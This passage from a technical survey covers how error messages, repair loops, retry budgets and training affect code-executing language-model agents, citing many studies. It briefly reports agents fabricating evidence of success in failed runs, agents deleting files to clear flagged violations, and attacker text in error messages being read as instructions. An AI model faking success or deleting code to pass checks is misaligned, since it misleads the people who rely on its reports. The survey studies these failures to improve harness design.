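On LiveCodeBench, whose algorithmic problems are closer to competition mathematics, showing the model its variables' values from one test fixed 22 of 449 failures, while fresh attempts fixed 29. Chance could explain the difference. If the model has chosen the wrong method, a record of its variables only shows how that method ran. So after a crash, a sensible default is to show the model the error, its message and the failing line, since a long record of variables may distract it.

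### Suggesting a next step

Many error messages also suggest what to do next. Programmers wrote most of these suggestions for other programmers, who can open a terminal or change a setting, while a model in a sandbox often can't.

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. 949 of the messages suggested a next step, but about half of those steps were correct only under conditions the server couldn't check, such as the caller having a terminal.

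They then tested how models react to such messages. They took tasks from a public benchmark, made one tool call fail, and continued from the same point with six different error texts. They used 24 scenarios for each of seven failure types. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, attempted each version three times. The models could call the task's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock. An attempt counted as a recovery if the task reached the correct state by the end of the turn.

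The table gives the average share of attempts that recovered. The generic message was "Operation failed." The other messages all stated the cause, and four of them also gave a next step. Two of these gave a correct step, one in vaguer wording and one in more specific wording. Another gave a step that used the wrong tool, and the last gave a step that the model had no means to carry out.

| Failure | Generic | Impossible step | Wrong tool suggested | Cause only | Correct step, vaguer | Correct step, specific |
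|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the wrong unit or format | 83% | 81% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Required field left out | 86% | 86% | 87% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Call to the wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Resource that doesn't exist | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 45% | 81% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| No permission | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
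| Rate limit | 59% | 8% | 66% | 5% | 6% | 88% |

In the first four rows, the mistake was in the model's own call, and the wording of the error message hardly mattered. The model had the faulty call in its context and corrected it even when the message was only "Operation failed."

The wording of the error message mattered a lot when the model couldn't see the fault in its own call. After credentials expired, a message stating the cause led to recovery in 82% of attempts. Adding "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", a terminal command, reduced this to 45%, even though the model had a login tool and had used it earlier. GPT-6 Astra fell furthest, from 75% to 6%, and in most of its failed attempts it left the repair to the user. GPT-5.5 lost only 18 points. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally, which would make a bad suggestion more harmful as models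 improve. But the small GPT-6 Luna lost 26 points, so generation alone doesn't explain the effect.

The rate-limit results show that even an accurate message can lead a model to stop. Models recovered in 59% of attempts after the generic text but in only 5% when told they had reached a limit. Part of this gap comes from the test, which accepted an immediate retry. A real service would probably have rejected one, so stopping wasn't unreasonable. When the message specified which call to repeat after a few seconds, recovery rose to 88%.

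A developer who can't rewrite a message can remove the harmful part. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete the suggested steps from the expired-credentials messages before the other models read them. Recovery after the terminal command returned to 82%. Removing correct steps didn't measurably reduce recovery from these failures, but the table shows that it would for a missing permission or a rate limit.

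When pandas, a Python data-analysis library, can't find an optional package, its error message suggests installing the package with pip or conda. The model can't follow that suggestion in Google's sandbox, where users can't add libraries. A list of the available libraries would probably help more.

### Syntax errors and name errors

Syntax errors and NameErrors caused by typos are mistakes in the model's own code. Xu and Wu's results suggest that a capable model can fix both from an ordinary traceback, so rewriting the message would help little. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that models fixed about 77% of name errors and 66% of syntax errors in generated programs. On the HumanEval problems, they fixed about 45% of failed assertions, where the code ran but gave the wrong output.

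The traceback is still worth including. Each faulty call in Xu and Wu's test was short and had one obvious mistake. In a hundred-line program, "Operation failed." would leave the model to search for an error that Python had already located.

A NameError caused by a stateless sandbox is more like the expired credentials, where the agent had logged in earlier and the session had since ended. Stating the cause helped there, raising recovery from 61% to 82%. Python reports only that the name isn't defined, so the harness could add the reason:

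```
NameError: name 'values' is not defined
  line 1: print(len(values))
Each block runs in a new process, so variables from earlier blocks no longer exist.
Define everything this block needs inside the block.
```

This wording is based on the analogy rather than on a test of Python errors, and it may have only a small effect. When May and colleagues told their model which variables had survived an interruption, it restarted less often, but its final results didn't improve.

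### When advice helps and when it hurts

Advice can also make a model give up too soon. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents tasks on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and injected errors such as rate limits and server failures. If an agent tried to finish with required steps missing, it received a neutral reminder to take one more turn in some runs. In others, it received advice that listed the unfinished steps and ended by telling it to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked.

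The main comparison covered 1,944 planned runs. GPT-4o mini succeeded 8.3 percentage points less often with the advice than with the neutral reminder. The differences for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 were 0.0 and +1.1 points, but missing results make both inconclusive. In 20 pairs of runs, all after rate limits of one or five seconds, GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the reminder. In each of the 20 failed runs, the agent still had six tools available, called none of them, and reported that it couldn't finish. A separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol found a similar drop of 7.9 points, all of it after bursts of server errors.

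The sentence about reporting an incomplete task may have caused this, but the advice differed from the reminder in several ways, so Gupta can't identify one cause. If that sentence is responsible, instructions meant to encourage honest reports of failure could also make models abandon computations they could have repaired. A harness could avoid this by giving the instruction only after the model has used up its retries.

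Gupta later revised the advice and added information about which operations had run. On six further tasks, agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 under neutral feedback. We can't tell how much of this gain came from the advice and how much from the added information. On the tasks used to develop the revised version, GPT-4o mini improved by 10.4 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model had no room to improve because they already completed every case that allowed recovery.

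Panthi and Abdelfattah's warning describes the problem and lists tools that could help the agent recover, and they tested the two parts separately. On ToolMaze tasks with hidden faults, the warnings raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools and returned when they restored it. A detailed description of the fault worked no better than a general caution. But on a held-out set of tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps, the warnings had no measurable net effect.

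For failed Python code, the equivalent of such a list might be the libraries the sandbox provides or the variables that still exist. Suggested fixes also help agents that repair software from written bug reports. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 65 complete reports. Removing the suggested fix lowered the odds of success by 35%, while removing the location of the fault had no clear effect.

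A harness usually can't suggest a specific fix, but it can restate the goal. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), feedback that located each rule violation in a codebase and stated a repair goal raised the repair rate of three coding agents by 43 to 48 percentage points. Agents could also remove a violation by deleting the file that contained it. The feedback normally flagged these deletions. Without that check, deletions by one Claude model rose from 2 to 29 of 125 runs. A model told only that line 12 failed might likewise delete the line. Reminding it that the block must still count the distinct values would make that less likely.

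### Where to put the message

Most harnesses put the error in a tool message, the part of the conversation reserved for tool output. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tests whether the position matters, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It groups errors by how the model should respond: repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct it if the error message identifies a bad value, and stop and inform the user if access is forbidden. The experiments compare five ways of delivering one sentence of guidance that states the appropriate response.

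| Form | Failed call and its error | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | At the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Removed | In a note at the end of the last remaining user message, or in a new one if the last message isn't the user's |
| C3 | Kept | In a note in a new user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | In a note in a new user message |

The note in C2, C3 and C4 also restates the failed call and its error, and its text is identical in all three.

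With the usual form, C0, many models gave up on errors they could have corrected. Qwen3-8B corrected a bad value in 2% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 23%. With guidance in the tool message, both corrected it every time. Xu and Wu found that wording hardly matters for faults in the model's own call, but they tested recent OpenAI models. Smaller open models may need an explicit instruction to try again.

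Position also mattered. After a temporary fault, Qwen3-8B never repeated the call with C0, repeated it in only 8% of cases with C1, and always repeated it with C2.

After C2 removed the failed exchange, however, Llama models kept calling the tool when they should have stopped. After an error that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with C0, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B rarely stopped even with C0, and it never stopped with C2, even when the message included "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed exchange remained and a new user message followed it. The model apparently needed its own failed call in the context in order to stop.

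C3 is therefore the safest choice overall, though not the best for every model. Without the two Llama models that C2 affected, C2 and C3 performed almost equally. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with C3. In histories from real coding sessions, C3 led to the correct next action in 55.6% of cases for one model and 57.8% for another, about 34 percentage points more than C0 for both.

The researchers then built C3 into the harness, the software that runs the model, with rules to detect each error and select guidance. On ToolMaze, success after visible errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain for the smaller models came from temporary faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The rules produced the right guidance for only 29.8% of visible errors and no guidance for 66.3%. When the harness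 had the exact fault type, success was another 17 to 19 points higher, even though the guidance was in the tool message, the weaker position. This suggests that developers should make sure the harness identifies errors correctly before worrying about where to put the guidance.

The same system had no measurable effect on the 24 tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which inject timeouts, missing tools and other faults. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The score is the share of fields in the final state that match a reference run. The guidance affects one decision in a long task, and a better decision may not change the final state.

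As they stand, these rules would do little for failed Python code. They give no guidance for a non-zero exit code because it has no single correct response. Judging by the published word lists, they would also give none for a NameError or an ordinary syntax error. A harness that runs Python already has the exception type, so it could give better guidance than general rules that must identify it from text.

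Putting error text in a user message also creates a security risk. Models tend to give a user's instructions more weight than tool output, and an error message can contain text that an attacker put in a file or web page. A safer version of C3 would put only the harness's guidance in the user message and leave the raw error in the tool message.

### Keeping or deleting the failed attempt

Deleting a failed attempt saves space and removes a bad example. When a reply breaks the required format, SpatialClaw replaces it with a short note about the violation, partly so that the model won't imitate the faulty reply.

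Very small models do tend to copy their failures. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a failed action $a$, such as a tool call or a program, the measure is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, e)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to writing $a$, $C$ is the conversation before the attempt and $e$ is the error. A useful error message should make the model less likely to write $a$ again, so $G$ should be positive. It was negative for every model. When the models chose among four possible tool calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

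Gumaan attributes 83% of this effect to the failed call being in the text, whatever the error message. Adding detail to the message made no clear difference, but quoting the failed call in it made repetition more likely. Python tracebacks quote the failing line by default. The effect also appeared when three of the models repaired short Python programs using real interpreter output. The traceback made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but their tendency to copy it was much stronger.

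In full tasks with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, deleting the failed attempt raised the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one from 31% to 80%, and the model solved 8 of 24 tasks instead of 10. Deletion returned the conversation to the state that had produced the mistake, and because the model always chose its most likely next token, it made the same mistake again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. When the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of the failure, repeats fell to 16%, but the model again solved only 8 tasks.

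Larger models seem to use the record of a failure as intended. In a similar measurement on tool calls, *Same Error, Different Recovery* reports a positive average $G$ for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The record made the failed call more likely in only about 12% of cases. Together with the Llama results, this favours keeping the failed attempt for models of that size.

Another reason to keep the failed program in the conversation is that a repair to Python code often changes one line and copies the rest, so a model that can no longer see the program has to write it all again. But a harness needn't keep every version. In Gumaan's tests, repetition became even more likely when the same failed call appeared two or three times. The harness could keep the latest version with its error and replace each older one with a single line. This would preserve the code the model needs to edit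 without filling the conversation with copies of the mistake.

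## Retrying and self-debugging while the model runs

A clear error message is only useful if the model gets another chance to run its code. The harness can provide that chance with a repair loop. In Python, a basic one looks like this:

```python
def solve(problem, budget):
    code = write_program(problem)
    for repairs_used in range(budget + 1):
        output, error = run(code)
        if error is None:
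            return write_answer(problem, output)
        if repairs_used < budget:
            code = repair_program(problem, code, error)
    return "The computation failed, so there is no verified result."
```

The model writes the programs and the answer, and the interpreter runs each program. The variable `budget` is the retry budget, the number of repairs the harness allows. With a budget of 2, the loop runs at most the original program and two repairs.

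The last line runs only if every program has failed, and it returns a failure report. If a developer replaced it with `return write_answer(problem, error)`, the model would have to answer with only a traceback to work from, and the loop would produce the abandoned computation it was meant to prevent. Existing systems use both designs. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a general loop that returns an error at the limit, while the SageMath experiment required an answer once a model had used its 15 tool calls. A harness can also let the model work out the answer by hand, provided the harness tells the user that no program ran successfully.

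Most studies of repair loops use programming problems that come with tests, so a repair counts as successful only if the new program passes them. Mathematics problems rarely come with tests, and the loop above accepts any program that runs without an error, even one that prints nothing or the wrong number. A developer can at least make the loop treat empty output as a failure.

### Early studies of self-repair

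In one of the first versions of this loop, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had a model write a program, explain it line by line, and revise it using the explanation and the test results. The loop allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three. GPT-4's accuracy at translating C++ programs to Python rose from 77.3% to 90.4%. It rose only to 78.4% when the model had to judge its code without running the tests, so nearly all of the gain came from running them. For GPT-3.5 on the same task, 38% of the successful repairs fixed a runtime error, and the rest corrected programs that ran but gave the wrong output.

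In *Reflexion* (2023), the model writes a short summary of what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the harness adds it to the prompt for a new one. Success on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, rose by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. On the HumanEval programming problems, the gain was as much as 11%.

Each repair uses a call to the model that could have written a new program instead. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the two at equal numbers of programs. On APPS, a set of interview and competition problems, GPT-4's success rate when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once was 1.05 times its rate with 20 new programs. When it wrote only two programs and repaired each ten times, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 new programs.

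A second experiment suggests why. When people explained the bugs in place of GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. With their explanations, GPT-4 could often fix a bug that it had failed to diagnose. Current models are much stronger, so these exact figures are out of date, but an equal-compute comparison is still the right way to judge a repair loop.

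Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repair stops working. They fitted a curve to the effectiveness $E$ of each successive attempt $t$:

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

A larger $\lambda$ means a faster decline. The number of attempts before effectiveness has fallen by $\theta$ percent is

$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{100}{100-\theta}\right)$$

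For Llama 3.1 8B, the decay rate $\lambda$ was 1.11, so effectiveness fell by 80% after $\ln(5)/1.11 \approx 1.4$ attempts, which the researchers rounded up to 2. Most of the 18 models they tested on HumanEval lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn then used $t_\theta$ to decide when to restart. At a restart, the harness cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. The total stayed at six attempts. With a restart at the 80% point, all nine models in this test improved, by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6% to 81.7%. With an earlier restart, at the 50% point, seven improved and two got slightly worse. They chose the restart points using results from the same 164 problems they tested on, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.

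### How many repairs to allow

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* gives the counts needed to calculate how often each successive repair works. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the HumanEval problems, with up to four repairs per problem. In total, 229 first programs failed.

| Repair | Programs still failing | Fixed by this repair | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | 78 | 34% |
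| Second | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| Third | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| Fourth | 114 | 4 | 4% |

The first two repairs account for 99 of the 119 successes. Most of the original programs ran but gave the wrong output, and the models fixed those less often than name or syntax errors. The first repair after a traceback therefore probably succeeds more often than the 34% shown here.

Newer models follow a similar pattern. Kiecker and colleagues let Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and the older GPT-4o mini attempt up to ten repairs in several software tools. The first three or four attempts produced most of the gain, and those after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing. But some tasks benefited from later attempts. In a plain chat loop for writing software tests, the fourth repair still raised the number of completed tasks by 12.7%, and the fifth by 5.9%.

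The feedback affected these curves more than the choice of model did. One tool had two versions, one that included the tests in the first prompt and one that didn't. Without the tests, the first repair increased completions almost tenfold, because the model learned from the first failure what its program had to do. When the model had seen the tests from the start, the first repair added only 4.6%.

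Harder code can also justify more repair rounds. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026) followed 113 programs that failed at first. With plain error messages, the models repaired 43 after one round and 67 after five, so more than a third of the repairs came after the first round. A retrieval method called Error-RAG helped in every round, raising the totals to 52 after one round and 88 after five.

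Asking the model to diagnose the error before repairing the code may also help. One comparison in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* used a prompt that asked what the error meant, what had caused it and how to fix it. Two repairs with this prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 when the prompt asked only for a corrected function. The difference between prompts was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 11.6 points with the diagnosis and 9.8 without it. The 70B model's accuracy before any repair varied by up to three points between runs, so part of its 5.5-point difference may be noise.

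*ToolCoder* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds a diagnosis step to a system that writes Python to call online services. After a traceback, the model reviews the code and tries again, typically up to three times. GPT-4o mini completed 85% of a set of film-database tasks with this error handling and 75% without it. The error handling also replaced nonexistent tools in the model's plans, so repairs to failed code explain only part of the difference.

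Judging by these studies, the limit of five regenerations in Google's *Code execution* documentation is enough for most problems the model can repair at all, though perhaps too low for unusually difficult code. Google doesn't specify what the model does after the fifth failure. A developer who wants an honest failure report should ask for one in the prompt and check that the response includes it.

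The right budget also depends on the kind of failure. Five repairs of a NameError take little computing time, but five repairs of a slow enumeration could each run until the 30-second limit. With the original run, that would add up to three minutes without a result. A harness could allow several repairs for quick errors and only one or two after timeouts, unless the new program uses a faster method.

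### Repairing or starting again

Suppose a model's first repair succeeds with probability 0.5, its second with probability 0.25 and its third with probability 0.125, because it keeps editing a program built on the same mistaken idea. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.875 \approx 0.67$$

If the model instead starts from scratch three times, and each new program independently succeeds with probability 0.5, the chance is

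$$1 - 0.5^3 \approx 0.88$$

These numbers are too favorable to restarting because they assume that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. A failure often means that the problem is hard for this model. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% chance of success on any attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The first attempt solves 50% of all problems. Most of the remaining problems are hard, so the second attempt solves only 18% of them, and the third solves 11% of those still left. After three attempts, the model has solved 63.5% of the problems, compared with 88% if the attempts were independent.

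In this second example, the success rate falls even though the model is as good at each problem on the third attempt as on the first. So a falling success rate, as in the HumanEval table or the decay curves, doesn't prove that a restart would work better, and one has to test restarts directly to find out.

Adnan and Kuhn's 2026 study of execution traces tested restarting from scratch on the BigCodeBench tasks that a six-program repair loop had failed to solve. A single fresh program solved 9.4% of these tasks. If six fresh programs were independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, at least one would solve about 45% of them, but the actual figure was 22%. Restarting also helped larger models less. Six fresh programs solved 26% of the remaining tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16% for the 72-billion-parameter model. A larger model leaves harder tasks unsolved, and it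 tends to write the same wrong program again.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* compares repair and restarting from the beginning, with five programs for each method on HumanEval:

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh programs | Tokens with repair | Tokens with fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
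| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair matched or beat generating fresh programs for the three larger models and used fewer tokens for all four. But the models generated the fresh programs with random sampling and the repairs by always choosing the most likely next token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error message.

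For a typical traceback, repair is the sensible first choice because the message identifies the line and a small edit often fixes it. A restart makes more sense once the model stops making real changes. On BigCodeBench, 28% of the repair attempts in Adnan and Kuhn's basic loop returned the previous code unchanged. The same Python program will usually fail in the same way in the same sandbox state, so the harness can check for identical code, skip running it, and restart on the next attempt.

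A restart shouldn't just erase the failure, because the model may repeat it, as Gumaan's small model often did. Random sampling makes a different program more likely. A summary of the failed method, as in *Reflexion*, might do the same, because the model can then avoid that method without copying its code.

### When another attempt is worth the cost

After a failed run, a model can try a repair or finish by hand. Let $r$ be the probability that the repair succeeds, $c$ the accuracy of the answer after a successful run, and $h$ the accuracy of an answer worked out by hand. If the model tries one repair and finishes by hand only when the repair fails, its expected accuracy is

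$$A = rc + (1-r)h = h + r(c-h)$$

This is higher than $h$ whenever $r > 0$ and $c > h$. A failed repair doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model can still work out the answer by hand afterwards. The only reason to stop is that another attempt uses tokens, time or tool calls.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time after a successful run and 50% of the time by hand. The next repair then adds $0.3r$ to its expected accuracy. With the declining repair probabilities used above, the attempts are worth the following:

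| Attempt | Chance of success | Expected gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 15 points |
| Second | 0.25 | 7.5 points |
| Third | 0.125 | 3.75 points |

Each gain applies only if the model reaches that attempt. A developer who requires each attempt to add at least five points would allow two attempts. If a restart had a 50% chance of success at the third attempt, it would add 15 points and be worth trying.

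The formula assumes failed repairs leave $h$ unchanged. In a real system, they might lower it by using up the tokens the model needs to finish by hand, or by filling its context with faulty code. The value of $c$ could also fall with each repair if the model gets its program to run by deleting the line that computed the answer.

If the program uses the wrong method, fixing its syntax still produces a wrong answer, so $c$ is not always higher than $h$. Bai and colleagues' figures don't show which is higher, because they pool easy and hard problems. To estimate $c$ and $h$ properly, a developer could save each attempt when a traceback appears, then continue it twice, once with a repair and once by hand.

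### Endless retries

Some agents keep trying long after retrying has stopped being useful, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with slow computations in the SageMath experiment. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether older models recognise an impossible task by giving them only functions that couldn't solve it. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up before its turns ran out than Qwen 2.5, which generally kept going.

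Wang and colleagues also disabled the first useful function an agent tried, but made sure there was another way to reach the answer. The agent received an error message with an instruction to try a different function, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy still fell from 71.4% to 41.1%. In 57% of its failures, its searches never found the function it needed. Repeating the disabled call couldn't have helped, and a better search would have helped the agent more than extra turns.

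*Failure as a Process* classifies what command-line coding agents mainly did in each of 1,184 failed runs after the point from which they never recovered. The annotations show how much effort the agents spent on unproductive retries.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
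| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Fabricated evidence of success | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach together account for 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the wasted steps. The true share of endless retries may be higher because the researchers excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally.

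Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, so a lack of error messages doesn't explain the failures. The main difference was that agents in successful runs more often responded to a signal while they could still recover. Task difficulty may explain some of this difference, since agents are less likely to understand the errors in harder tasks.

The signals also tended to arrive late. In half of the failed runs, the decisive mistake had happened by step 7, but the median first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to change directory at step 2, and the command failed without any output. GPT-5 then built a website in the wrong place and saw its first error at step 23. An error that immediately produces a Python traceback is easier to repair than a truncated list of values, which can mislead a model for much longer, as the silent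 command did.

Successful recovery attempts took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. The researchers suggest limiting the length of a recovery, but a strict limit of five steps would cut off many attempts that would have succeeded. It might be better to ask the agent for a new diagnosis after about five steps without progress.

Waiting longer also gives the agent more chances to fabricate, which typically began at the step where recovery became impossible. Ideally, a harness would ask for an honest failure report at that step, but it would first have to recognise the step. The researchers gave a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the early part of each run and asked whether the agent was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 28.8% of lost runs, even when given the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten lost runs before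 recovery became impossible. Most of the agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Recovering from a failed approach

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines repeated failure as at least three equivalent failed actions with no meaningful change, new information or necessary wait between them. Running the same test after different repairs doesn't count. A harness could use this rule to catch the most obvious repetition, stop the current approach and require the model to diagnose the problem again.

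Xie and colleagues also wrote a procedure for agents that have to continue from a failed attempt:

1. Inspect what the attempt left behind, such as files, settings and running processes, and decide what to trust.
2. Go back to the original instructions and restate what the result must satisfy.
3. Diagnose the failure and check the approach with a new, independent test. If the approach fails the test, discard or redesign it.
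4. Keep, repair, isolate or discard each thing the earlier attempt left behind.

In the constructed AIME example, the first step would show that `values` no longer exists. The second would restore the requirement that $a$ and $b$ differ. In the third, the model could list the possible values up to 10 by hand (5, 7 and 9) and check that its method counts 3. The original loop does, but the faulty algebra gives 5 because it counts every composite $n+1$. The model would then keep the loop, discard the algebra and rerun the whole computation in one block.

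Xie and colleagues used this procedure to guide a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as it recovered from failed attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. They trained the smaller model on the successful recoveries, leaving out the detailed procedure, and then used reinforcement learning that started partly from its own failures. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20.2% to 25.8% after training on the recoveries and to 34.8% after reinforcement learning. It also solved 28 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, up from 22. These gains come from training, so they don't show how well the four steps would work as a prompt.

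Even the trained model recovered from at most 32% of errors in planning, implementation, verification, and managing time and other resources. Its recovery rate was higher only for misused terminal commands, the error category closest to a Python call that fails with a traceback.

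## Training models to repair their code

Xie and colleagues trained a small model on records of successful recoveries, which included both the errors and their repairs. Several other groups instead remove failed code from the training data, because they want the model to write working code the first time.

Both approaches respond to the outcome reward, which credits a crash as much as its repair when the answer is correct.

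Suppose that in the constructed AIME trajectory, the model adds the missing definition after the NameError for `values` and gets 70. Training on the whole record teaches the model what to do after a NameError. Replacing the failed block with the repaired one instead teaches it to define variables in the block that uses them, which prevents this error but gives it no practice repairing the errors it will still make.

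### Starting new attempts from a failure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, use the model's own failures as starting points for further practice. Their models call simulated services and file commands, not a Python interpreter. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a request, and GRPO updates it as usual. The reward depends on the format of the tool call, how closely it matches a reference call, and the length of the response.
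2. The system picks out every attempt whose call has an invalid format or doesn't fully match the reference, and attaches an error message. Invalid formats get a fixed message. For other errors, a simulator writes one or two sentences in the style of a real service. The simulator is a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples. It sees the correct call but has instructions not to reveal it.
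3. The original conversation, the failed call and the message together form a new starting point. The model makes a fresh group of attempts from there, and GRPO compares them only with each other. The system uses the newest failures first, because the model may no longer make the older ones.

The third step helps because successful repairs are rare in ordinary training. Suppose a model hits an error in 20% of its attempts and repairs a quarter of those errors. Only 5% of attempts contain a successful repair, so a group of eight has a 34% chance of including at least one. If all eight attempts start from the error, the chance is 90%. Kang and colleagues prove a related result for tool use in general. For the same number of samples, resampling at the tool call is more likely than starting over to produce a correct attempt that uses a tool.

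Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a multi-turn version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which allows up to 20 retries per error. Each column below compares versions of the same Qwen3 model.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 19.4% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 17.1% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| New attempts from failures, with one generic message | 17.8% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
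| New attempts from failures, with specific messages | 20.4% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

For the 8B model, the generic message accounts for about 1.3 of the 4 points gained over GRPO, and specific messages add the rest. For the smaller models, the generic message accounts for only about a fifth of the gain. Practising from failures helps somewhat on its own, but most of the benefit depends on a message that describes the problem.

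Python supplies such a message whenever code crashes, so a developer wouldn't need the simulator for tracebacks. But the simulator may be more helpful than Python because it has the correct call and can name the wrong parameter. Two people judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages did not leak the answer, but a message that doesn't contain the answer can still narrow the search.

Most of the improvement came from recovering after errors. Among tasks where the 8B model made at least one error, the share it eventually completed was 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. Its success rate without any error was only 1.75 points higher. Extra training doesn't explain the method's advantage over GRPO. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave both methods 432 updates, GRPO scored 41.8% and their method scored 46.8%. GRPO had scored slightly higher, 43.8%, with 312 updates. These update counts don't include the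 computation needed to run the simulator.

In one file-handling task, the model had moved a log file into another folder, and its next search of the file failed. When trained with ordinary GRPO, the model guessed at the path and then invented an argument for the command that lists files. With the new training, it looked up where the file was and then searched it there.

The method would need to change to teach repair in mathematics. Its reward scores the tool call, so the model must correct the call to get the reward. If the reward scored only the final answer, a model that starts from a traceback could still get full reward by counting by hand. A developer could prevent this by using problems that are too hard to solve by hand, as Cheng and colleagues did, or by also requiring the answer to appear in the code's output.

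### Repairs that nobody demonstrated

Some models, such as ReTool, a 32-billion-parameter system from 2025, learn to fix code without any special treatment of errors. In one attempt its developers published, the code failed because a function wasn't defined. The model wrote that the functions had to be in the same scope, then revised the block to include them all.

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) shows a similar repair by a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations. The model's code treated a number as a list and raised a TypeError. The harness returned only the last line of the traceback, which the model used to correct the function and reach the right answer.

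In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for error correction in responses with correct answers. It found error correction in 25.8% of these responses from ReTool and 38.0% of those from their own 32B model. They attribute the higher rate to training without demonstrations, which they think preserves a wider range of behaviour.

That explanation is uncertain because ReTool started from an instruction-tuned model and SimpleTIR from a base model, and their training differed in other ways too. A model that makes more mistakes also has more to correct. ReTool scored higher on the 2024 AIME, at 67.0% compared with 59.9%, so frequent correction isn't a sign of a better model.

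### Replacing the failure with its correction

Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, let the model repair its Python code and then edit the record as if the failure had never happened. When a block fails, the system shows the model the traceback and allows up to three tries at a block that runs. It then measures how similar the failed code $c$ and the working code $c'$ are, using Python's SequenceMatcher, which calculates

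$$s(c, c') = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in both programs. The replacement depends on this score:

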